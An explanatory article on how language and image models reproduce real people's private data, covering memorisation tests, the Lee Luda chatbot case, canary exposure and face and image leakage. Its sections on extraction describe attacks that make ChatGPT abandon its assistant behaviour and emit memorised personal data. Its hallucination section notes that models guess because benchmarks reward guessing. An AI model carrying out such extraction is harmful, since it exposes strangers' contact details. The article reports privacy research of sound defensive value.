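# Machine-learning outputs that revealed real people and real facts without their designers intending it

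## How a model's output can come to be about a real person or fact

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Chatbots, image generators and programs that sort photographs by face are all made this way, and their makers offer them for general tasks such as drafting letters, illustrating pages and finding pictures. Occasionally, such a system produces output about a real person or thing without its makers intending it. The output may be a stranger's phone number, a passage from a private document, or the town where a photographer lives.

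The *designed scope* of a system is what its makers built and offered it to do, judging by their own statements and the product's purpose. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists summarising, translating and creative writing among ChatGPT's uses, and says the company trains its models to avoid responding to requests for private or sensitive information about individuals. Giving out a private person's number therefore falls outside the designed scope, whatever the cause. An output has a *tie to the real world* when it matches a real person, place or document closely enough to affect someone or reveal something. A made-up character who is merely called John Smith has no such tie, but an output that gives a real John Smith's correct street address does, as does an invented phone number that turns out to be somebody's.

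Only documented outputs of systems in public use count as evidence here. Laboratory studies help explain these outputs, because researchers can search a model's training data and repeat a question thousands of times. But researchers often study small models that few people use outside research, and the rates they find do not carry over directly to commercial products.

### What training leaves in the weights

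A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, is essentially a very large set of numbers called *weights*. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two of the model's calculating units. Early in training, the model's predictions are largely random. Software gives it text with the next word missing, compares its prediction with the word that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___".

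The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training a model. Developers first collect and filter the *training data*, the examples used to set the model's weights. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The model also learns *refusals* at this stage, meaning that it declines certain requests, but it keeps the underlying knowledge or ability. The pre-training data ends at a date called the *knowledge cutoff*.

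Personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable living person, gets into training data along with other text. OpenAI filters out sites that aggregate personal information but acknowledges that its training data may still incidentally include some. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimated that the Pile, an open collection of 383 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), contains roughly 278,000 US and Canadian phone numbers written without a country code and 12.6 million email addresses.

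Whether the weights contain any of this text is disputed. OpenAI says that its models do not store or retain copies of their training data, and that learning only adjusts the numbers. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, take the opposite view and point to GPT-Neo 6B, an open model that can emit nearly a gigabyte of its training data. They argue that this data must be in the weights because "there is nowhere else it could be" (quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). The two positions are closer than they sound. A model contains no file of sentences that someone could open and read, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a trained model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, and some sequences are so probable that they come out exactly or nearly so.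 An undated OpenAI explainer also concedes that models may occasionally repeat widely quoted training content. *Memorisation* is the storage of a specific training example in the weights, so that the model can reproduce it exactly or nearly so.

The weights also hold general patterns, such as the format of a phone number. Subramani and colleagues found that their test models were about five times as likely to reproduce a real phone number's area code as the full number.

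### How an answer comes out, and what the product adds

To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It usually picks partly at random, which engineers call *sampling*, so the same question can get different answers. Always picking the most likely token is called *greedy decoding*.

Suppose a model has four digits of a phone number left to generate. If training has given each correct digit a probability of 0.99, sampling completes the number correctly about 96 times in 100. If all ten digits are equally likely at each step, it does so once in 10,000 times. The reader sees a complete, well-formed number in either case.

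In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine why a model produces a number when it has none stored. A *hallucination* is a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different wrong dates. A birthday, like the last digits of a phone number, follows no pattern, so for each person 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. From this they derive that, after pre-training, a model should hallucinate on at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong. They argue that post-training does not eliminate hallucinations because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer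 and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score.

A chatbot includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A model's *context* is everything it receives when it answers, and the user's question may be a small part of it. The context usually begins with hidden instructions. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7. They cover the knowledge cutoff and optional features such as memory, and they direct the model to look for a suitable tool before saying it has no access to a person's location, calendar or files.

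A model can draw the same fact from its context or from its weights, as a change noticed by the software developer Simon Willison shows. The hidden instructions for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025, because the model would otherwise produce answers denying it. Anthropic dropped the sentence for version 4.7, which had a later cutoff. The fact was now in the weights, so a user asking who was president would have noticed no difference.

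Products also add personal facts to the model's context. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT can infer a user's general location from their internet address and turn "restaurants near me" into a search for restaurants in San Francisco. Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, can include the user's approximate city in its instructions to the model, but only if the user turns this on. Memory features carry details from one conversation to the next. OpenAI says that since April 2025 ChatGPT has also compiled memories from past chats in the background, in addition to those users ask it to save. In *retrieval*, a product fetches text from the web or a database while answering and gives it to the model.

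### One phone number, four routes

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for the phone number of a small bicycle shop's repair desk. The user dials the number it gives, and a woman who has never worked there answers. The chatbot could have memorised her number, been supplied with it, inferred it or produced it by chance.

Perhaps she once posted the number on a cycling forum, near the shop's name, and the post ended up in the training data. Deleting the post after the training cutoff would not stop the model from producing the number. A memorised number should come back with web search off, from a new account, and for unrelated users. It should come back most readily when the question resembles the text that surrounded it in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable if the model produces it by greedy decoding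 when given the words that preceded it in training.

In tests, models rarely recall phone numbers this way. The largest model that Subramani and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion weights, exactly completed 3.3% of ordinary US phone numbers and nearly 20% of email addresses. Their whole sample had only 483 items of all kinds, so the phone figure is based on very few correct completions.

A phone number that a model wrongly gives for a shop may still have been memorised from its training data. *HALoGEN* (2025), which traces false answers back to training data, lists as one cause facts that were in the data but that the model used out of context. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) found the same with phone numbers. Of 100,000 replies from a laboratory chatbot, 3,206 contained a phone number. Numbers that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training data almost always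 appeared in the wrong context, for instance as the chatbot's own number. Seventy-two of the numbers occurred in the training data exactly once, and these included real mobile numbers.

The number may instead have been *supplied* from outside the model. An online directory might still list it under the shop, although the shop gave up the line years ago and the phone company has since assigned the number to her. If so, the model should not give the number with web search off, and its answer should change when the directory changes. The answer can also include facts from after the model's training cutoff. Or the user may have bought a second-hand bicycle from her and typed her number into an earlier chat, and the product kept it. Then the same question from another person's account should not produce the number.

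*Inference* is working out a fact that nobody stated, from signals in the input combined with what the model has learned. (Engineers also use the word for running a finished model.) For example, if the shop's office, workshop and fax lines end in 40, 41 and 42, and the woman in the flat upstairs is on 43, a model with the first three numbers in its context may produce hers simply by continuing the series. An inferred output should change with the clues, so if the shop's lines ended in 50, 51 and 52, the answer should become 53. Inference should also work for people and places that never appeared in the training data.

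Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, conclude that much of what earlier work had counted as memory was completion from cues. They gave multilingual models the text that preceded real phone numbers in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 0.23% of the numbers, and only where the text already contained most of the same digits, often in a fax number or a neighbouring extension. Subramani and colleagues did not separate out such cues, so their 3.3% may include some completions of this kind. Neither result settles how much today's far larger models memorise, since larger models within a family tend to memorise more.

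The last possibility is a *chance match*, an invented output that happens to fit a real person or thing. Chance matches are more likely for phone numbers than they seem. A North American number consists of an area code, a three-digit exchange code and four further digits, so each exchange has 10,000 possible numbers. If 6,000 are in use, an invented number with a valid beginning will reach somebody six times in ten, and models learn valid beginnings well. If the match is due to chance, the digits will probably vary between attempts, and the person who answers will probably have no connection with the subject of the output. Varying digits suggest that the number was invented, but repeated digits don't rule it out, because greedy decoding can return the same invention every time.

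Longer strings are less likely to match by chance, but even a long match can wrongly suggest that a model memorized the text. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings from Wikipedia text outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from text inside it.

An output can also combine these routes. A model may have learned a phone number's area code in training, read the exchange code on a web page and invented the remaining digits. Outsiders can seldom run all of these checks. Most developers keep their training data closed, and Anthropic publishes more of its hidden instructions than many but not the versions it uses when web search is on.

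### Leakage and unintended capability

If the model memorised the woman's number from its training data or was given it in the context, the event is *leakage*, the reproduction of a fact that somebody had written down. If the model worked the number out, the event shows an *unintended capability*, an ability to establish a fact nobody gave the system. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes between reproducing training examples and deriving sensitive attributes from the input. A chance match is neither, since the system had no information about her.

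People confuse leaked facts with inferred ones because the output can be identical. A developer can in principle trace a leaked fact to a training document and remove it, but an inferred fact has no such source document. The ability that produced the inference may be the same one that lets the model continue a table or correct an address. Developers don't write such abilities in. The model learns whatever patterns help with prediction during training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

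Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with training-data leakage or with protecting users' chats from direct exposure. Inference, leaks through software agents, and the gathering of scattered public facts together accounted for less than 8% of the papers.

Their catalogue of incidents records the model's role, whose data came out, and who saw it. The last two largely decide whether the bicycle-shop reply is harmless. If the user had saved the woman's number, the chatbot has shown it to someone who already had it, and the worst result is a confused errand. Showing the same number to another customer would be a breach. Repeating a number from a current public directory reveals little. Repeating one memorised from a post she has since deleted undoes her decision to take it down, and inferring one from her neighbours'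 numbers may expose a number she never published. If the system invented the number, it has disclosed nothing about her, but she still gets the call and may get more if other users receive the same answer.

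## Private text from the training data repeated in answers

In December 2020 the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a Facebook chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old woman at university. People chatted with it as if they were messaging a friend. It had more than 750,000 users in its first three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Some of its replies contained real people's names, addresses and bank account numbers, according to Kim's *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*. Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* also mentions phone numbers.

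Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021, amid suspicions of a leak and complaints about the chatbot's remarks on sexual minorities and disabled people. The company denied that any identifying information had leaked. According to Buaeri's *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed*, it said that before using the data it had removed names, nicknames, email addresses, all numbers, and any English letters that might form part of an email address. If so, the chatbot could have revealed only bank account numbers that the original senders had spelled out in words.

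The data came from customers of two other Scatter Lab apps, Science of Love and TextAt. Science of Love customers submitted conversations from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, and paid for an analysis of how much affection the messages showed. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people to develop and run Lee Luda. Scatter Lab had not obtained consent from the other people in those conversations.

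On 28 April 2021 the Commission announced that it had found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), the first in the country for indiscriminate use of personal data by an AI company. According to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the apps' privacy policies had mentioned "new service development", but the Commission held that users could not have inferred from this phrase that a chatbot would use their private messages. It also found that Scatter Lab had trained its model without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in the conversations. This finding is hard to reconcile with the January denial, unless the company had cleaned only the smaller set of sentences that it used for replies. Even that cleaning would have failed, because users saw names and addresses in the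 replies.

Some of the data had also leaked through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From October 2019, Scatter Lab had posted AI models there, together with 1,431 sentences from the conversations. The sentences contained 22 first names and 34 locations, down to the neighbourhood.

After the decision, Scatter Lab said it took full responsibility and cited the need for "proper personal information processing". This admission concerned its handling of the data and did not settle what the chatbot had told its users. About 300 people had meanwhile joined a lawsuit, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary of the judgment by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that training the chatbot was scientific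 research, which needs no consent. The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won, or roughly $73 to $290. That July, Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the company had appealed.

### Stored sentences and memorised ones

The Commission found that Scatter Lab had put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a response database, and that Lee Luda selected one of them to send as a reply. The private details therefore came from retrieval, not memorisation. Unlike most chatbots that use retrieval, Lee Luda sent the retrieved sentence itself as the answer.

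The chatbot repeated its training data from a database. The 100 million sentences in it were selected from the same KakaoTalk conversations that Scatter Lab had collected for training. Deleting a woman's message from the database would have stopped the chatbot from sending it, even with the same weights. A text-generating model that had memorised her message could still have produced it after every stored copy was deleted, until the company retrained or altered the model. The lawsuit concerned storage in both the database and the model. Kang reports that Scatter Lab planned to destroy the model and the response database after the investigation, and that the plaintiffs asked for the database and the original conversations to be preserved as evidence.

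Scatter Lab wanted its chatbot to sound like a real young woman, so it had the chatbot send messages that real young women had written in private chats. It did not intend to identify them. Any account number in a reply was one that somebody had typed into a private chat, so it could not have been inferred or produced by chance. Even the harmless replies were strangers' private messages, although users could not tell unless a name or number appeared.

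### Two definitions of memorisation

When a generative language model repeats a private passage that is not in its context, the passage must have come from its weights. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines two ways to test for this.

A string from the training data is *extractably* memorised if someone without access to that data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce the string word for word. It is *discoverably* memorised if the model produces it when given the exact text that came before it in training. (*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* had used the word "extractable" for this second test.)

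Suppose the woman from the bicycle-shop example once wrote on a forum, "Selling my old cargo bike, call me on", followed by her number. A researcher who has the training data can type in the first part of the post and see whether the model adds the number. If it does, the number is discoverably memorised. If a stranger who has never seen the post can prompt the model to produce the number, it is extractably memorised. Extraction by a stranger threatens her more directly, but the researcher's test is easier to run and can reveal memorised text that no outsider has yet extracted.

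In practice, the two tests identify overlapping sets of strings. Nasr and colleagues compared them on 16,647 sequences from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B. The model had discoverably memorised 5,010 of these and extractably memorised 2,417, with 1,799 in both groups. The other 618 extractable sequences appeared in response to unrelated prompts but not to their own opening words. The researchers suspect this happened because the discoverability test used greedy decoding instead of sampling.

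Both definitions require an exact copy, which lets a program search billions of tokens for matches. They exclude a passage with even one changed word, so the counts tend to be too low.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The first large demonstration used GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with short snippets of web text and searched Google by hand for what it wrote. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, or roughly 0.00001% of the training data. Other researchers had the training data of the models they tested and could prompt them with about 50 tokens of it. They were finding that models had memorised around 1%, which is 100,000 times the share confirmed for GPT-2.

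Nasr and colleagues showed that memorised text had seemed rare in responses to ordinary prompts mostly because nobody had been able to check enough of the output. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, had each generate a billion tokens, and used a sorted index to search the models' training data for matches. They counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical. They chose that length by comparing an existing training collection with news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from quotations, they found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

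Such copies made up between 0.16% and 1.4% of the open models' output. The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-2, comparing its output with nine terabytes of web text because its training data was not public. They found 165,628 different matching 50-token sequences. This number can't be compared directly with the earlier 600, because a long passage contains many overlapping sequences, but the hand search had clearly missed most of the copied text.

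ChatGPT at first seemed much less likely to repeat its training data. When the researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind it at the time, to continue random snippets, only 0.02% of its output matched the web text, compared with 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model without the conversational training. They then found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce text like that found on web pages. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages word for word, the longest over 4,000 characters.

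The recovered text included poems, computer code, abstracts of research papers, and an email signature with its owner's contact details. To measure how much of it was personal, the researchers searched 15,000 of the outputs for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details, and looked these up in the web collection. They report that 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained real personal data that the model had memorised. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% did. Because these figures come from an attack designed to break the model, they do not measure how often an ordinary user would have come across a stranger's details.

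In another experiment, the researchers took the 1,000 longest memorised passages that ChatGPT had produced, gave it each one without the last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while the related model without conversational training completed 75%. Conversational training had made the text harder to extract this way but had not removed it from ChatGPT's weights, since ChatGPT had already produced every passage in response to the other prompt. A developer who ran only the standard completion test would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised very little.

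The total amount of training text that ChatGPT memorized is uncertain. The researchers estimated at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, but they thought this was much too low because the same statistical method had badly underestimated GPT-Neo 6B until they collected far more output. If ChatGPT followed GPT-Neo's pattern, it would have memorized hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. The nine terabytes of web text they used to check outputs were also incomplete. When they searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their own collection.

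The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI in August 2023 and published their findings three months later. The prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tried. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, describes a second attack and reports thousands of training examples recovered from commercial models such as ChatGPT. Both attacks undo the effect of the training that makes a model behave as an assistant, and they show that a commercial chatbot can contain large amounts of private text that normal testing does not reveal. But the detailed figures are for a model from 2023, and later models differ in size, training data and safeguards, so the 16.9% figure can't be assumed to hold for chatbots in 2026.

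### How researchers prove that a model has memorised something

If a long passage of output appears word for word in the training data, that is enough to prove the model memorised it. The ChatGPT output included an exact bitcoin address and web addresses containing long random codes, which a model would practically never produce by chance. An outsider can also compare how predictable a text is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. If the text is highly predictable to the model but compresses poorly, the model has probably memorised it.

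Memorisation of personal details is harder to prove because they are short. A phone number has only about ten digits, well under the 50-token threshold, and a model can sometimes produce a real one by chance. To prove memorisation, researchers need to know what the model would have output if the number had not been in its training data.

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues solved this by planting the text themselves. They made up a sentence such as "the random number is", followed by randomly chosen digits, and added it to the training data. These planted strings are called *canaries*, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Since the digits are random, nothing else in the data could help the model predict them. After training, the researchers compare the probability that the model gives to the planted number with the probabilities it gives to all the other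 numbers that could have stood there, and rank them from most to least probable. From the rank they calculate the canary's *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

Nine random digits allow a billion possible numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, the second term is log₂(1), or zero, so the exposure is about 29.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 19.9. At the halfway rank, 500 million, the exposure is 1, and for the least probable number it is 0.

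Exposure measures how much the model would help someone guess the number. Each additional point halves the number of candidates that person would have to try before reaching the right one. Exposure can also be used to test whether the model learned anything about the planted number. If it had learned nothing, every rank would be equally likely, and the probability of an exposure of at least *k* would be about 1 in 2 to the power *k*. An exposure of at least 1 would occur half the time, at least 10 about once in 1,000 times, and at least 29.9 about once in a billion.

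Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, so researchers often score a sample and use it to estimate the canary's rank. They can also plant some canaries once and others many times to measure the effect of repetition.

A high exposure doesn't mean that users will see the planted number. It could be the most probable of the billion candidates and still appear in only one answer in 10,000, because the model spreads the remaining probability over so many others. The method only works for someone who controls the training, so nobody outside the company can use it on a chatbot that is already on the market. A canary also doesn't reveal which real people's details the model has memorised.

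### Email addresses and phone numbers

Two studies from 2026 measured how much open models, whose training data can be searched, had memorised real personal details. Subramani and colleagues used the discoverability test on their 483 details from the Pile. Given up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail, the largest model they tested, Pythia-6.9b, completed 13.6% of the details exactly, including about 14% of the IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). The smallest, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7%.

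*On the Privacy of LLMs* tested what an outsider without the training text could extract from GPT-J-6B, also known as GPT-Neo 6B. The researchers prompted the model 5,000 times with only an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were blank, and repeated the whole run three times. They compared the results with emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. About half a million Enron emails are public, and the Pile includes a processed version of them. On average, a run produced 374 different email addresses that occur in the Enron emails, along with 76 phone numbers.

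Each run produced about 4,963 different strings in the form of an email address, and only the 374 verified ones, or 7.5%, were on the list. With a smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, and prompts that asked for contact details more directly, only 27 of 1,632 addresses were verified. An earlier study using the same model and prompts had counted 245 email addresses without checking them against the training data, so some may have been invented. The verified counts could miss real addresses, because those from other parts of the Pile would not be on the Enron list.

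With ChatGPT, 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data really did. The difference is probably because ChatGPT under attack was copying whole passages that already included contact details, while GPT-J was writing new emails, which needed addresses even when the model had no real ones to use.

### Were the details remembered or guessed?

The objection Luo and colleagues raise about cues applies to email addresses as well as phone numbers. A prompt that mentions Anna Kovacs contains the first half of anna.kovacs@gmail.com, so a model that has never seen her address may still complete it correctly. Luo and colleagues measure such cues by finding the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target, then dividing its length by the length of the target. If the prompt contains the fax number 020 7946 0140 and the target is 020 7946 0141, the first ten of the eleven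 digits match and the cue score is 0.91. For an email address, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately and take a weighted average.

The researchers tested three multilingual models on nearly 49,000 email addresses, and a similar number of phone numbers, from web pages in 32 languages that were in the models' training data. Given the preceding text, the largest model completed 527 email addresses, or 1.08%. The average cue score was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with a cue score below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. The detailed results include a few completions at low scores, such as an English phone number at 0.20 and a Belarusian email address at 0.

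In a test similar to a canary test, the researchers also compared the model's performance on email addresses it had and hadn't seen in training. They collected 16,826 further examples and removed every email address that occurred in the training data. At each level of cue, the model completed the unseen addresses about as often as those it had been trained on. If it had memorized the addresses, it should have done better on the ones it had seen.

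When the researchers gave the model only a person's name and asked for the email address, about 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name. Phone numbers were almost never correct. The few exceptions were all in Russian, and in each the prompt included the person's email address, which contained the phone number's digits.

This is a serious problem for any count that relies on the text around a detail, including the 13.6%, because the text before an email address often contains its owner's name. The IP address results of Subramani and colleagues also fit the objection. The models got each of an address's four parts right less often than the one before it, as one would expect if they were copying the beginning from a neighbouring address in the same text and guessing the rest. Partial memory could produce the same pattern.

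The blank-header experiment avoids the simplest form of the problem, since an empty header contains no names or digits. But the model could still have guessed the addresses. Many Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com, so a model that has learned this form and some common names will produce real addresses without having memorised them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* acknowledges this but argues that "either way a real person's contact detail is exposed." That is true for the person concerned, but it doesn't establish whether the model had memorised the address.

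Counting how often each address occurs in the training data gives better evidence of memorisation. The study pooled 315,000 outputs from seven models and three kinds of prompt, and recorded which of the Enron addresses appeared in them.

| Times the address occurs in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
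| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

A model that was only guessing from a pattern should do about equally well on rare and common addresses of the same form. Guessing could still explain some of the increase with frequency, because the most frequent addresses may belong mainly to Enron employees and so follow the company's pattern more often. This explanation works less well for phone numbers, which show the same increase but can't be worked out from a name. The models produced 1.4% of the numbers that occur once and 26.3% of those that occur at least 46 times. Guessing within Enron's telephone exchanges would produce some real numbers, but there is no obvious reason it should favour the most repeated ones so strongly.

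In their own tests without cues, Luo and colleagues asked the largest multilingual model for lists of personal email addresses or phone numbers. Its answers contained 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, a success rate of about 0.3% for each. They regard this as negligible, partly because the answers often included general addresses beginning with "info@" or "service@". They also gave GPT-J the text that came before each address in the Enron emails, and it completed 333 addresses, or 0.95%. The average cue score was 0.77 for these and 0.55 for the rest, so cues helped here too, but the gap was narrower than in the multilingual tests.

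The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Luo and colleagues took their examples from general web pages, where a private person's phone number probably appears only a few times. Enron addresses appear in signatures, and again in every reply that quotes the original email. Models seem to recall a detail rarely when it appears only a few times in their training data, and much more often when it appears dozens of times. The cue objection therefore weakens the claim that models routinely memorize the contact details of ordinary people. It does not apply to the long passages recovered from ChatGPT, because the prompts contained none of that text.

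### What makes memorisation more likely

Repetition has the largest effect in these studies. The Enron addresses that occur at least 14 times make up about 20% of the total but account for 83% of those recovered. Training on the same data several times can have a similar effect, even if each document is in the collection only once. Nasr and colleagues suspect this is one reason ChatGPT had memorised so much. Companies often train a smaller model for longer than is strictly efficient because it is cheaper to run than a larger one. Good text on the web is limited, so this may mean going through it repeatedly. In the models Nasr and colleagues tested, removing duplicates before training only slightly reduced the amount of text that could be extracted.

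Larger models also memorise more. This shows most clearly in the Pythia family, whose models were trained on the same data in the same order. Given blank email headers, the model with 160 million weights produced an average of 6 verified Enron addresses per run, the one with 410 million produced 88, and the one with 1.4 billion produced 263. The share of addresses that were real also rose, so the larger models were not just writing more addresses. Size predicts memorisation less well across families. Nasr and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, which are about the same size, differed more than sevenfold in the share of their output that was copied. Some of this difference may reflect how closely each model's training data resembled the text used for checking.

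Longer prompts usually draw out more private text, but not always. When Subramani and colleagues shortened their prompts from 80 tokens to 10, the model's answers became less similar to the real details. With GPT-J, the first twelve words of a real Enron email produced 180 verified phone numbers per run, compared with 76 for the blank header. The two prompts produced about as many email addresses as each other (413 and 374), and the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model did better with the blank header. A longer prompt may help because it matches a particular training document more closely, so that the model continues with what came next, or because it contains more of the name or number being sought. Only the first is evidence of memorisation, and a test that varies prompt length without controlling for such cues can't distinguish the two.

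## Generated faces and pictures that match real people

In February 2019 Phillip Wang launched This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows a realistic portrait. Each refresh of the page creates "an entirely new face from scratch", according to PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don't Exist* (2019). "None of these people exist," according to the Design Museum's *This Person Does Not Exist*. The software composes each face from random numbers instead of retrieving a photograph, but the weights that turn those numbers into a face come from training on photographs of real people.

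Wang used StyleGAN, a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) from the chip company Nvidia. A GAN consists of two models trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers (512 of them on Wang's site) into an image. The discriminator receives a mix of photographs and generated images and classifies each as real or generated. Training makes the discriminator better at this and the generator better at producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator never receives the photographs directly, but reproducing a face from them is one way to get an image classified as real.

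Most image generators since then, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, have been *diffusion models*. In training, software adds random noise to a real image, and the model learns to predict the noise so that the software can remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. Different starting noise should lead to different pictures, but if the model has memorised an image and its caption, that caption can lead to the same image from many starting points.

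### Did the invented faces belong to anyone?

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, tested the belief that GAN faces are always new people. They trained their own GANs on photographs labelled by person, so they knew whose faces each model had learned from. They also trained a face recogniser on different photographs of 8,631 people, including everyone in the GANs' training data. The recogniser had to match every generated face to one of these people, so a single match was weak evidence. They therefore generated about 17,000 faces, twice the number of people, and flagged anyone matched around 20 times or more.

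When StyleGAN was trained on 40,000 photographs of 111 people, 69.5% of the people the test flagged were in the training data, compared with 1.3% expected from random guessing. With 880 people in the training data, the test did little better than chance (14.3% against 10.2%) and correctly identified only three of them.

Including many other people in the training data did not protect those who appeared in it often. In another experiment, the training data contained 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. Of those flagged, 56.2% were among the 80, compared with 0.9% by chance. Some generated faces closely resembled a person in the training data but had a different pose or expression, so the model had learned the face without copying any one photograph.

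Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs. Webster and colleagues did not test the generator behind Wang's website, and the closest evidence concerns its successor, StyleGAN2. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Tinsley and colleagues compared 69,372 StyleGAN2 faces with 57,094 real photographs. The earlier study found some leaked identities, but not many, and the five face recognisers it used did not all flag the same ones.

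### Training photographs recovered from image generators

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies of whole photographs. Stable Diffusion had been trained on 160 million captioned images, too many to test, so they focused on those repeated most often. To find near-duplicates as well as identical files, they used another model to summarise each image as 512 numbers and compared the summaries. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most repeated images, or 175 million in total.

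The researchers first searched for memorised pictures without using the training data. If at least ten of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical, they flagged those pictures as probably memorised. Plain grey backgrounds made unrelated pictures seem similar, so the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures using the tiles that differed most. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images pixel by pixel, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and counted a distance of up to 0.15 as a match. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

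By this measure, they recovered 94 training images. Inspecting the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye brought their total to 109, or about one image for every 3,200 captions. (They report 13 additions, which would make 107.) In 58% of the recovered images, the main subject was a recognisable person. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, produced her Wikipedia portrait almost exactly, at a distance of 0.031.

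Most of the recovered images occurred at least 100 times in the training data. Each repetition adjusts the weights towards the same picture, as with the frequently repeated Enron addresses. But the researchers had searched only repeated images, so they were bound to find mostly those. They therefore also tried the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered none. With Imagen, a larger Google model, they recovered three of the 500 most unusual images. Each of the three had occurred only once, so a model can memorise a picture from a single copy.

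In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data still produced copies. Some were what he calls template copies, which match most of a training image but differ in part, making them harder to detect.

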